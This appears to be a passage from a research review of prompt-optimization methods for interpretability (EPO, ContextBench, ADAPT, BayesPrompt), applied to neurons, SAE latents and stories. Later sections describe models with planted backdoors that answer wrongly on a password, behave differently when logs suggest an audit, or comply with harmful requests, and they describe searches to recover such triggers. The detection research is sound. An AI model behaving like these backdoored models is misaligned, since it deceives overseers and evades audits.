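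Thompson and colleagues first tried EPO on an output, searching for text that would make the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B predict "dog" as the next token. A model gives every token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. Here f(t) was the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token, so a positive value means that "dog" is the most likely next token. The researchers excluded prompts containing "dog" because the search otherwise tended to repeat the word.

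The table shows three of the prompts they found. Each of the last three columns gives the prompts' scores for a different λ, using the natural logarithm of the perplexity as the cross-entropy.

| Prompt | Logit difference | Perplexity | Cross-entropy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your" | 1.13 | 94 | 4.54 | 0.68 | −3.41 | −12.50 |
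| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 208 | 5.34 | 2.71 | −2.10 | −12.77 |
| "canine not running", then code symbols, "shown standing" and "The" | 4.57 | 6,718 | 8.81 | 3.69 | −4.24 | −21.87 |

The third prompt is best at λ = 0.1, the second at λ = 1 and the first at λ = 3. The best of the three changes at about λ = 0.38 and λ = 2.66. The logit differences mean that "dog" is about 3 times as likely as the next most likely token after the first prompt, 26 times after the second and 97 times after the third.

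The prompts also suggest different explanations. The first begins with the French word for "animals" and ends with "rile your", after which "dog" is a natural continuation. The other two use the word "canine". With the same model and target, a researcher who set λ to 3 might conclude that the model had completed a familiar kind of phrase, while one who chose 0.1 would see a synonym surrounded by fragments of code.

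### The Pareto frontier

The most useful λ varies by target, so EPO searches with several values at once and the researcher can compare the results. These results approximate a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts for which no other prompt does better on one measure and at least as well on the other. All three "dog" prompts lie on the frontier that the search found, because each step down the table improves the logit difference and worsens the perplexity. A prompt with a logit difference of 3 and a perplexity of 300 would not lie on it, because the second prompt is better on both measures.

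Choosing prompts by a weighted score can miss part of the frontier. A prompt with a logit difference of 1.8 and a perplexity of 150 would be a compromise between the first two in the table, but no value of λ would make it score higher than both, so EPO would discard it even if a person found it the most informative of the three.

### How EPO searches

Thompson and colleagues used prompts of 12 tokens and eight values of λ, spaced by equal ratios from 0.1 to 10. Their algorithm works as follows:

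1. Start with eight prompts made of random tokens.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the penalized score and shortlist 512 tokens for every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one randomly chosen token with one from the shortlist for that position.
4. Run the model on all 256 new prompts to measure their activation and cross-entropy.
5. For each λ, keep the prompt with the highest score. The same prompt can win for more than one λ.
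6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, pick a λ at random between 0.667 and 6, keep only the best prompt for that value, and rebuild the population from it.

Competition among all 256 prompts lets a useful change spread. If a swap makes a garbled prompt much more predictable, the new prompt can take a place reserved for a higher λ. The search performed much worse when one prompt was not allowed to fill several places.

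The restarts in step 6 help the search escape local optima, which are prompts that no single swap can improve even though better prompts exist. A restart discards the progress made in seven places, but within about ten rounds the new population was usually much better across the whole frontier. A full run tests 76,800 prompts and took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

Local optima are common in readable text because many words span multiple tokens. Suppose a prompt contains "walrus" (split into "wal" and "rus"), but "dolphin" (split into "dol" and "phin") would work better. Changing one token at a time first produces "dolrus" or "walphin", which the fluency penalty will probably reject. Later variants of EPO, including two introduced in *ContextBench*, use other language models to rewrite several tokens at once.

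### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues decided how predictable a dream should be by measuring ordinary 12-token extracts, whose cross-entropy averaged 3.7 nats. Two standard deviations above that average is 5.9 nats, so they treated anything below about 6 nats (a perplexity of roughly 400) as within the range of normal text. The first two "dog" prompts fall within this range, although neither is good English.

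They studied one neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B in detail, running EPO 60 times from different random starts. Many of the prompts that excited it most contained phrases for introducing an example:

| Kind of phrase | Ending of the prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| Ordinary | "(eg" | 4.95 | 5.93 |
| Spanish | "ejemplo" | 9.66 | 7.64 |
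| Stacked | "(ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| Stacked | "example f.ie." | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| Misspelled | "Exsample" | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| Misspelled | "For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |

The misspellings and the Spanish word are useful evidence because they use different tokens from the ordinary phrases. A neuron that responded only to the token "example" would probably not respond to "ejemplo" or "(eg". This is a version of the paraphrase check, and the neuron does well on it. A search of ordinary text could find the common phrases but would need a lot of text to find a rare misspelling such as "exmaple", which also excited the neuron.

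Stacked phrases such as "example f.ie." are rarer still, and that one may never have appeared in the model's training data. Thompson and colleagues infer from them that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases, and that the search combines the phrases to raise the total. This is plausible, but the published prompts do not establish it, because they also differ in their other words. One prompt that ended with a plain "so for example" scored 10.13, higher than any stacked prompt with a listed score. A better test would keep the rest of the prompt fixed and compare "for example", "i.e." and both together.

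The other words may matter too. Four of the 14 prompts the paper lists for this neuron contain "percent", "percentage" or a percent sign, and two others mention a frequency and a price. The neuron may respond more strongly to examples that involve numbers, or the search may have produced these words by chance. Deleting them one at a time would help show which explanation is right.

The researchers also compared the dreams with the 64 passages that most excited the neuron in 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. Among texts with a cross-entropy of 4, which are fairly predictable, the dreams produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the passages did.

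### What weaker activations leave out

Phrases about examples account for almost all the activations above 5, but many unrelated prompts can raise this neuron's activation to around 5. Saying that the neuron detects examples therefore describes its strongest responses. If the model often uses weaker ones, that description is incomplete, and a search for the maximum is badly suited to finding what is missing. Another neuron, in layer 3, had no clear meaning even at its highest activations. It seemed to respond to words such as "modules" and "subsystem", to numbered list items and to the word "depending".

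The usual explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so one neuron has to represent several. A well-known example in *Feature Visualization* is a neuron that responded to cat faces, fox faces and cars. In the more recent *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern models are understandable, and that researchers misread the classic evidence for such mixtures, including a neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

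In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what excites a neuron and what it adds to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel, but in both cases it made the answer "John" more likely.

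EPO measures only what excites a neuron, so it cannot detect a shared effect of this kind. The weaker triggers of the "example" neuron might have a common effect on the output, or none. The EPO experiments also did not change the neuron, so they do not show whether the model relies on it.

### Readable text for random directions

Dreaming works even when the target has no known meaning. Thompson and colleagues also chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers and searched for text that moved the activation as far as possible along each one. When they restricted the results to a cross-entropy below 6, EPO's prompts did nearly as well as the best passages from 100 million tokens of the Pile. Fairly ordinary text can therefore score highly on a random direction.

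People can often find a pattern in such text as well. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed two annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how each set was chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most excited a neuron, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that scored highest on a random direction, so finding a pattern did not indicate that a direction was special.

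The patterns also depended on where the sentences came from. One neuron's top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia were statements that began with a date, and those from novels described people taking out an object. The annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections.

Optimized prompts have the advantage that they don't have to come from a particular collection of text. But the fluency penalty favours phrases that were common in the language model's training data, and readers can be just as quick to read a meaning into these prompts as into examples from a collection. A fair test would mix prompts optimized for real neurons with prompts optimized for random directions and ask people to explain each one without knowing which kind it was.

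### EPO on SAE latents

Thompson and colleagues suggested trying EPO on SAE latents, which researchers hope will have fewer unrelated meanings than neurons. Another group tried this in 2024 on two small open models, GPT-2 Small and the first version of Gemma 2B. One of their first targets was a latent in GPT-2 that seemed to respond to text about legalizing things. On the first attempt, EPO found a mostly readable prompt that excited the latent more than any passage in a sample of about three million tokens. Cardoso and colleagues describe the prompts from this 2024 study as moderately interpretable.

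For most of the latents the group selected in Gemma, the optimized prompts matched what the group expected from the passages that excited the latent most. One exception was a latent the group had labelled "something is prohibited". Its optimized prompts were mostly about meetings, so the group concluded that the label was wrong. This is a good use of the method, since a prompt that contradicts an explanation is harder to dismiss as wishful reading than one that confirms it. "Meetings" would need the same checks before it could be accepted as the correct label.

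The experiments also showed that a fluency penalty can favour unreadable text. Gemma gave high probability to odd fragments such as "increa" and "secon" at the very start of a text, so the penalty favoured them as opening tokens even though they did not help explain the latent. The group reduced the problem by placing the usual opening of a chat message before each prompt. For another latent, which responded to the word "quite", some of the prompts that activated it most strongly just repeated that word many times. The group showed prompts with lower activation instead because they were easier to read.

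They also tried to excite the legalization latent and a latent for Wonder Woman on the same token. The search failed with a normal fluency penalty. With a very weak penalty, it raised both activations, but each stayed below the level it could reach alone. The two concepts may rarely fit together in a readable phrase, or the search may have missed a phrase that would have worked.

### How much one run can show

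The 60 runs on the "example" neuron differed only in their random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting text. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, the range was 0 to 8.6. Since the neuron's meaning was clear only at activations above 5, a researcher who got one of the weakest runs could have missed its connection to examples and labeled it differently.

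This variation comes from random choices during the search as well as from the starting text. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from identical starting prompts on 50 SAE latents, most of them difficult. For each latent they compared the best and worst final activations, and the median gap was 20% of the highest activation in a large sample of ordinary text.

A disappointing run is therefore weak evidence that no better prompt exists. Suppose one run in three finds the phrases about examples. A single run would miss them two times in three, but ten independent runs would all miss them less than 2% of the time. Because different seeds get stuck in different places, repeated runs can also find different triggers for the same neuron. The researchers working on pictures got similar variety by requiring their images to differ.

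The prompts within one run are much less independent. Cardoso and colleagues observe that EPO's population quickly converges on minor variations of a single prompt. For one neuron in layer 17 of Pythia-12B, eight of the 12 prompts on the published frontier are versions of the same sentence about a hit "on TV, streaming online". They are similar because they derive from the same earlier prompt, so together they are little more than one piece of evidence that the neuron has anything to do with television. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons, including this one.

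## ContextBench: can readable edits recover a known cause?

Nobody knows in advance what a neuron responds to, so researchers have no correct answer to compare with the explanation that an optimized prompt suggests. They can create a case with a known answer by training a model to behave a certain way when its input contains a trigger (a backdoor), as the organizers of the 2023 competition did. They can then search for text that produces the behaviour and check whether the search returns the trigger.

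*ContextBench* includes ten models with planted triggers among its 715 tasks. In each task, a method has to write or edit a passage of 10 to 100 tokens.

| Task | Number | What the search tries to raise | A good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 205 | The latent's activation | Readable text that strongly excites the latent |
| Stories | 500 | The logit of one next word minus that of another | A new sentence that makes a different ending natural |
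| Models with planted triggers | 10 | The logits of the trained response | The trigger |

ContextBench takes its latents from two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It uses latents that differ in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. The story tasks use 100 handwritten stories with five target words each.

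### Changing several tokens at once

*ContextBench* introduces two variants of EPO that can escape local optima by changing several tokens at once.

EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o (a 2024 OpenAI model) the current prompts, ranked by score, every 50 rounds. GPT-4o then writes new prompts, including grammatical paraphrases of the best ones and others that test different guesses about what the best ones have in common. EPO scores the new prompts and continues its search. GPT-4o does not see a description of the latent or, in the story tasks, the target word, so it has to infer the goal from the prompts.

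EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model trained to fill gaps in a text using the words on both sides. Every 15 rounds, the method keeps the 25% of tokens that activate the latent most, keeps each other token with 25% probability, and has LLaDA replace the rest. In a 36-token prompt, it keeps about 16 tokens and replaces about 20. The method needs a separate score for each token, so the researchers left it out of their story results, where each text gets only one overall score.

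Both variants make prompts easier to read, but they add words that the target model did not select. LLaDA has no information about the latent, so a theme in the words it fills in may come from LLaDA's training. Tokens that survive many rounds of refilling are better evidence of what activates the latent.

### Results on SAE latents

ContextBench compared only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats, or a perplexity of about 20 to 8,100. The lower limit excludes repetitive text and the upper limit excludes gibberish. The researchers chose these limits to match human writing, but the upper one is loose compared with the 6 nats that Thompson and colleagues allowed for shorter prompts. The two studies used different models, however.

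The table shows how often each search produced a higher peak activation than three alternatives.

| Search | Beat GPT-4o | Beat the top passages from a text collection | Beat GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 97.3% | 95.1% | 92.4% |
| EPO-Assist | 98.7% | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 98.6% | 96.9% | 92.4% |

GPT-4o lost this comparison almost every time, even though it received a description of each latent and the passages that activated the latent most. The cross-entropy limits removed more than half of its texts, but this does not explain the result. Its texts averaged 45% of the highest activation in the text collection with the limits and 68% without them, while EPO's texts averaged 311% with the limits. A newer model might narrow this gap.

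The variants improved on plain EPO by much less. EPO-Inpainting beat it on 60% of latents and lost on 37%. EPO-Assist won on 57% and lost on 38%, a difference small enough that it could be chance. Both gained most on latents that respond to many different words, perhaps because a language model can then suggest more alternatives.

EPO's advantage over GCG depends on how the two are compared. When the researchers used the average activation over the whole text instead of its peak, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even within the same cross-entropy limits. Cardoso and colleagues also found that GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of 486 latents when they ignored fluency and took the best of six GCG prompts.

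An activation three times as high as any in a large text collection also calls for caution, because the model may never reach such a value in normal use.

In two cases, the searches corrected a misleading impression of a latent. The passages that most activated one latent were mainly about recent celebrities, but the EPO methods activated it more strongly with text that mentioned famous people from the past. The latent therefore seems to respond to fame more generally, and the text collection may have contained more about recent celebrities. The second latent had a misleading description on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents. The searches showed that it responds mostly to the digit "1", whereas GPT-4o relied on the description and did worse.

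These corrections are useful because the searches did not start from the descriptions, so the descriptions did not bias the results. But the corrections still need testing. For the second latent, a researcher could replace "1" with "2" and with "one" in otherwise identical sentences. The latent detects a character if only "1" activates it, but it may represent the number if "one" does too.

### Stories and the two meanings of "rash"

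In one story, Max checks the forecast, packs extra water and climbs a steep trail. The search can rewrite only the sentence about his preparations, and must make the model predict that he reaches the summit "injured" instead of "triumphant". EPO produced "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear." A reader could have guessed that this would work, because unsuitable gear makes an injury more likely.

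GPT-4o did better than EPO on 87.5% of the stories and better than EPO-Assist on 83.3%. It had the target word, and writing a sentence that leads to a given word requires only ordinary knowledge of language. Access to the model's gradients helps more when the cause is hard to guess, as with the latent for "1".

EPO also beat human writers on 76.6% of the stories, partly because it had more attempts. The comparison used each method's best sentence, and EPO produced 940 sentences while people wrote 67. On average, EPO's sentences within the cross-entropy limits improved the logit difference by 1.80, and the human sentences improved it by 1.78.

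The researchers used edited story sentences to check whether cross-entropy matches human judgement of fluency. Five people rated 80 sentences from 0 to 5, with 20 each from EPO, its two variants and GPT-4o. The rank correlation between the average rating and negative cross-entropy was 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is good evidence that cross-entropy can separate natural sentences from broken ones. It is weaker evidence for finer distinctions, because a mixture of very good and very bad sentences is easy to rank. The raters judged only fluency, not whether the sentences explained the model's prediction.

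In another story, a young politician proposes a healthcare plan after working with policy researchers, and economists find it "sound". EPO had to make "rash" more likely, and it replaced the sentence about the politician's research with "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." The grammar is poor, but each word is readable and the theme of illness is obvious. Shingles causes a skin rash. The task called for "rash" in the sense of "hasty", but the score measured only the logit of the token "rash", which is the same in both senses.

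A more fluent sentence could have hidden the problem. Suppose the search had returned "He had recently recovered from shingles and a fever." This fits the story, and a reader might conclude that the model expects illness to make politicians careless. The following tests would separate the two explanations:

| Test | If the model judges the plan hasty because the politician was ill | If the model is thinking of skin |
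|---|---|---|
| Measure the probability of "reckless" | It rises | It stays about the same |
| Replace "shingles and a fever" with "pneumonia" | "Rash" stays likely | "Rash" becomes less likely |
| Replace "shingles" with "measles" | "Rash" stays likely | "Rash" stays likely |

The last test is a reasonable paraphrase check, but it cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A paraphrase check is useful only if the new wording keeps the proposed concept and removes the likely alternatives.

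The researchers inspected results for 20 randomly chosen stories to see how common such shortcuts were. EPO inserted the target word in eight of them, used a second meaning in one and reversed the implication with a conjunction in one. EPO-Assist inserted the target word in two and used neither of the other shortcuts. A simple filter can reject prompts that contain the target word, but it would not have caught "shingles".

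Some shortcuts are informative. In one story, EPO added "however" to the end of a sentence about new locks and an alarm, which changed the likely ending from "secure" to "vulnerable". This suggests that the model treats "however" as a sign that the story is about to turn, much as a person would.

### Recovering planted triggers

Three of the ten models with planted triggers answer science questions wrongly when the input contains a password of one, two or three tokens. A fourth does so when a system log suggests somebody is auditing it. A fifth, from an earlier study, produces a hostile message when given news headlines from July 2023. The other five comply with harmful requests when the input contains a longer password.

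The table shows results for 50 randomly chosen prompts from each method. For the headline trigger, GPT-4o rated how closely each prompt resembled a *New York Times* headline from after July 2023.

| Planted trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| One-token password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token or three-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of an audit | 0% | 0% |
| News headlines after a certain date | 1.1 out of 10 | 0.0 out of 10 |

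The researchers attribute the failure on longer passwords to the lack of any reward for finding part of one. If the model's answer changes only when the whole password is present, adding the first token doesn't improve the score, so the search doesn't favor keeping it.

The score of zero for the audit trigger may be partly due to a strict test. GPT-4o was given one optimized prompt and three real triggers and had to pick the odd one out, which it always did. A prompt could fail this test by being less fluent than the real triggers, even if it mentioned an audit.

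The searches sometimes produced the behaviour without the trigger. Prompts for the password models caused some wrong answers, though fewer than the real passwords did. In some cases, EPO added a second question before the original one, and the model answered the added question instead. The scoring counted this as success, although the model was not withholding an answer it knew.

EPO had partial success with the headlines. Some of its prompts mentioned the war in Ukraine, AI chips or the company Meta, and one used the name of a COVID variant that did not appear in the training headlines. Several of these subjects date from before July 2023. But the model's training contrasted headlines from July 2023 with ordinary ones from 2017 to 2019, so the model did not need to learn the exact boundary. It may have learned to recognize news from after 2019. If so, the prompts are a more accurate description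 of what the model learned than the official description of the trigger.

A general difficulty with planted triggers is that researchers know what they put in the training data, but the model may generalize from it in ways they did not intend. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a model to respond to various names and titles of one US president. The names of two other presidents then triggered the response up to 97% of the time. A search that returned one of those names would have missed the planted trigger but found another that works.

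Hughes and colleagues built about 800 models with planted triggers, and none of the three gradient-based searches they tried recovered one. They had more success with a much simpler method, inserting each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the trigger itself, into about 150 test prompts and counting how often the behaviour appeared. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Including the trigger among the candidates made this easier, but a scan of the whole vocabulary would include any one-token trigger anyway, so this method could often find such triggers when the gradient searches did not.

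The same experiment shows why a high score does not identify a trigger. One model was supposed to label harmful messages as safe only when it saw the trigger. The trigger ranked first, but its rank meant very little because 97% of the random tokens had the same effect.

### Removing the obvious explanations

Some searches can recover longer triggers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, planted a harmless-looking three-token phrase in models that sort texts into categories, for example positive and negative reviews. A search for words that make a model answer "positive" naturally finds positive words, which hide the trigger. The researchers therefore gave each candidate z the score

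J(z) = M(z) + λ × C(z)

where lower is better. M is the average probability of the correct category minus that of the target category, so it falls as the candidate pushes the model towards the target. C measures how closely the resulting change in activation points from ordinary texts in other categories towards ordinary texts in the target category. The penalty λC removes candidates that work because of their normal meaning.

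In one model, "Effective" had the lowest M of about 30,000 tokens, while one token of the trigger ranked 830th. The penalty changed the order:

| Candidate | M | C | J with λ = 50 | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Effective" | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 2,354 |
| Token from the trigger | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 2 |

The full search keeps the best single tokens, tries adding others to them, and repeats. On ten copies of a larger model that sorted questions by topic, it recovered 25 of the 30 trigger tokens with one way of planting the trigger and all 30 with another. Without the penalty, it recovered five and eight, respectively.

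This works partly because one token of the trigger has some effect on its own, so the search can build the phrase gradually. It also relies on the trigger being unrelated to the category. When Li and colleagues planted a trigger made of two strongly positive adjectives, their method detected it in none of ten models. Because the search penalizes ordinary meaning, it cannot easily find a cause that consists of it. The search is also slow, taking about 23 hours for one small model.

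### Aiming at a direction instead of an output

*ContextBench* suggests that the output token may have been too indirect a target. For the audit model, the researchers trained linear probes to distinguish inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. They ran EPO again, using the activation along the probe's direction as the score. The new prompts were much closer to the intended trigger and made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases.

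A hypothetical trigger with two parts, A and B, shows how a direction can help:

| Parts in the prompt | Score based on the output | Score based on the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 2 |
| B only | 0 | 2 |
| A and B | 5 | 4 |

Targeting the direction instead of the output lets the search add A, keep it and then add B, even though adding A produces no useful signal in the output.

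The success rate is also some evidence that the direction influences the model's answers, because the prompts that activated it changed those answers. This would be less likely if the probe had detected only an irrelevant difference between the two groups of inputs, though the same words could have changed the answers without acting through the direction.

However, the researchers needed examples with and without the trigger to train the probe, and they had these because they had planted the trigger. An investigator with the same examples could often identify the trigger by reading them. The experiment therefore shows that EPO can turn a good internal target into text, but not how to find that target when the trigger is unknown. It also covers only one model.

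*Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) had proposed a similar approach, which would first locate an internal representation connected with a behaviour and then optimize text to activate it. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such a representation without examples of the trigger. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply to prompts on certain subjects, such as fruit. They then looked for steering vectors that produced the reply on unrelated prompts, and compared these vectors with SAE latents to see which concepts the vectors resembled.

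The best method found the triggers of all three models. In one case, the researcher doing the search knew only the reply. The most similar latents covered a mix of subjects, including personal relationships, medical conditions and astrology. He identified the trigger by writing prompts with different combinations of these subjects and checking which produced the reply. The task was easier because the replies hinted at the triggers. The fruit model's reply, for instance, mentioned not liking fruit, although the search also succeeded with only the words "I won't answer".

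The method failed in more realistic tests. In one, Qin and colleagues looked for vectors that made an ordinary Llama model answer "Phobos and Deimos", the two moons of Mars, when asked to name two moons. The vectors produced the answer, but none of the ten latents most similar to them was related to Mars. Like the sentence about shingles, the vectors had the desired effect without using the expected concept.

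The choice of direction also matters. One of the three gradient-based searches in *ToxScreen* also targeted an internal direction, in this case for the behaviour itself, such as refusal, and it too failed to recover the triggers. Hughes and colleagues report that the direction associated with a backdoor often differs from the direction for the behaviour it produces. The successful probe in *ContextBench* had learned to detect the trigger, whereas a direction for refusal represents only the trigger's effect, which many different inputs can produce.

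## ADAPT: does a fluency penalty make prompts more informative?

A fluency penalty sacrifices some of a prompt's effect to make the prompt readable. *ContextBench* justifies this tradeoff by proposing that fluent inputs are more likely to occur when people use a model, and that they reveal more about how it works. The first claim is surely true, and Cardoso and colleagues tested the second while developing a new search algorithm called ADAPT.

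### How ADAPT searches

ADAPT searches for a ten-token prompt that activates an SAE latent as strongly as possible at the last token. It starts with several independent beam searches. Each search builds texts from likely tokens, as BEAST does, and keeps only the best few texts at each step. Unlike BEAST, ADAPT can add tokens in the middle of a text as well as at the end.

Inserting words in the middle of a text matters because the score depends on the last token. Suppose a latent responds only to the word "magnet". Once a text ends in "magnet", appending any other word lowers the score, so a search that could only append would produce "magnet magnet magnet". Inserting words earlier can improve the context while keeping "magnet" last.

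ADAPT then improves the best prompts over 25 rounds. In about half the rounds it swaps tokens using a gradient shortlist, as GCG does, and in the others it draws replacements from the model's own predictions. It also divides the prompts into three groups according to the beam search they came from. Each group always keeps its best prompts, which stops one early success from filling the population with near copies of itself, as happens in EPO. A fluency penalty starts near zero and rises to 3.0 in the later rounds.

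The researchers compared four searches on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They ignored fluency and counted only which search produced the higher activation.

| Search | Beat GCG | Beat beam search alone (BEAST) | Beat EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| Beam search alone | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |

GCG did better than beam search in the earlier layers and worse in the last ones. The two often failed on different latents, which is probably why combining them works well.

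### Noisy gradients and unlucky runs

Cardoso and colleagues tested how good the gradient shortlist is by replaying GCG searches on 50 latents. At each step they drew 64 replacements from the 1,024 tokens the gradient ranked highest and 64 from the model's predictions, then recorded which ones raised the activation.

The improvements from the shortlist were spread almost evenly across the 1,024 ranks, whereas an accurate gradient would have concentrated them near the top. The largest gains did come disproportionately from the highest ranks, so the gradient occasionally identifies an excellent token, but it ranks the rest of the shortlist poorly.

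Some of the useful tokens drawn from the model's predictions ranked at the very bottom by gradient. These were mostly punctuation and formatting marks, so GCG may leave out punctuation that would help.

The starting text also matters. In the experiment that found large gaps between runs from the same starting text, three runs began with a text the model had written and three with random tokens. The model-written start led to higher activation in 62% of comparisons. The choice of texts may partly explain this advantage, because the researchers had picked the model-written start as the best of six in their main test and the random one as the worst.

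### Does a penalty help the search avoid dead ends?

A fluency penalty might help a search even when readability doesn't matter. The space of garbled prompts may contain many local optima where a search can get stuck, and a preference for fluent text could help the search avoid them.

However, a search can also get stuck on fluent text, as EPO can on words of several tokens. In *BayesPO*, Zhou and Ou (2026) used a search to fill in the missing third line of a famous four-line Chinese poem, given the last line. The search started from the poem's first line, which is fluent but wrong there, and never moved on from it. It found the correct line only when they ran nine copies in parallel, let some accept much less probable text, and let the copies exchange results.

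Cardoso and colleagues tested the idea by running GCG on 50 mostly difficult latents with penalties of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Larger penalties lowered the activation across the whole set. Some loss was inevitable because a penalized search trades activation for fluency. Any activation gained by avoiding dead ends was too small to make up for this loss.

The experiment covers only a fixed penalty applied from the first step. ADAPT applies most of its penalty late, after the search has found a promising prompt. The researchers did not compare ADAPT with a version that had no penalty. The result also does not contradict Thompson and colleagues, who thought that EPO escapes dead ends partly because it uses several penalty strengths at once.

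### Does a penalty help people see the pattern?

To test the other claimed benefit, three raters, one of them a study author, judged prompts for 60 latents. For each latent, they saw three prompts in random order, one from GCG, one from GCG with a penalty of 1.0 and one from ADAPT. They also saw an explanation of the latent and the ordinary texts that activated it most. They scored each prompt from 1, for no discernible pattern, to 5, for an obvious pattern that matched the texts. A score of 3 meant that the pattern made sense given the explanation but was not visible in the prompt alone. Agreement between the raters was 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

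The fluency penalty made no significant difference to the scores, but ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than both kinds of GCG prompt. Among GCG prompts made without the penalty, those with higher activation tended to have clearer patterns, with a correlation of 0.645. Nearly all the prompts that activated a latent more strongly than any text in the collection had a pattern the raters could recognize.

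This is possible because a prompt can show a clear pattern without being a sentence. In a separate experiment, ADAPT searched for a prompt that would activate two latents at once, one for Marvel superhero films and one for magnets. It returned "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the". The prompt is ungrammatical, but anyone who knows that Tony Stark is a Marvel character can recognize both subjects in the adjacent words "Stark" and "magnet".

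There are several reasons to be careful with the rating study:

- The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and the raters had them in view. The scores therefore show how easily people recognize a pattern they already know about, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. A stricter test would show only the prompt, ask the rater to name the concept, and check the answer on new text.
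- Fifty of the latents were mostly difficult ones, and the researchers added ten on which activation was high. Adding cases from one end of a range tends to strengthen a correlation, so the figure for a random sample of latents could be lower.
- The penalty may have been too weak to change much. At 1.0, a rise of two nats per token in cross-entropy costs a fifth of the maximum activation for a neuron that peaks at 10, but only 2% for a latent that peaks at 100. Thompson and colleagues warn that targets on different scales need different penalties, and most of the rated latents came from the last three of the six layers, where activations are typically much higher.

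So a mild penalty helped readers little in this study. Stronger penalties reduced activation. They might still have made the patterns easier to see, but nobody rated the prompts they produced.

### Why ContextBench seems to disagree

EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents in *ContextBench*, but GCG beat EPO on 63.2% in the ADAPT study. Both studies used Gemma 2 2B, but they compared the methods differently.

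| | ContextBench | ADAPT study |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that counted | Only those between 3 and 9 nats per token | All |
| GCG prompts per latent | Three, from separate runs | Six, optimized independently |
| EPO prompts kept at a time | Eight, in each of three runs | Six, in one run |
| Prompt length | 36 tokens | 10 tokens for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |
| Activation measured at | Whichever token had the highest | The last token |

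The fluency limits in *ContextBench* removed 182 of GCG's 306 texts, leaving none for 22 of the 102 Gemma latents. The 92.4% therefore describes only the latents for which GCG produced at least one text predictable enough to meet the limits.

But the limits explain only part of the gap. Without them, EPO's texts still averaged 3.33 times the highest activation in the text collection, compared with 2.18 times for GCG's. The researchers ran GCG as a version of EPO that keeps one prompt instead of eight, so EPO probably tested about eight times as many candidates in each run.

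The ADAPT study gave GCG and EPO the same number of prompts and candidates. GCG used them for six separate attempts, and only the best counted. EPO spread them over fluency penalties from 0.1 to 15, so most of its prompts were unlikely to reach the highest raw activation.

The two results are therefore compatible, and neither measures a fluency penalty's effect. EPO's most active prompts probably come from its weakest penalty, which is close to none, so comparing them with GCG's prompts mostly compares one shared population with several independent runs. The experiment with four penalty strengths is better evidence because only the penalty changed.

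### BayesPrompt

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, make a stronger case for fluency. They start with a language model's answer, such as "Roger Federer", and search for a question that would lead to it. They argue that searches return gibberish because the usual score leaves out how probable the question itself is.

Their remedy is Bayes' rule. If q is a question and a is the answer, then

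P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) × P(q)

where P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives the answer and P(q) is the probability of the question as a piece of text. Taking logarithms gives the score

log P(a | q) + log P(q) = log P(a | q) − n × H(q)

where n is the number of tokens and H(q) is the question's cross-entropy. This is EPO's objective with λ equal to the length of the prompt. It also gives a reason for that value: a question that is ten times less probable as text must make the answer ten times more probable to score equally well. No such rule exists for a latent, whose activation is not a probability.

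The score P(q | a) also favours questions that could plausibly have led to the answer, whereas a search for the highest activation looks for an extreme input. Searching with this score is closer to looking for what normally causes a response, at least if the text to which the model assigns high probability resembles what people write.

The algorithm samples questions instead of searching for a single best one. At each step it proposes to replace, insert or delete a token. It always accepts a change that raises the combined probability, and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. If the probability halves, for example, it accepts the change about half the time, after a correction for how often it proposes each change. The starting question comes from a second model, which the researchers trained to work backwards from answers to questions.

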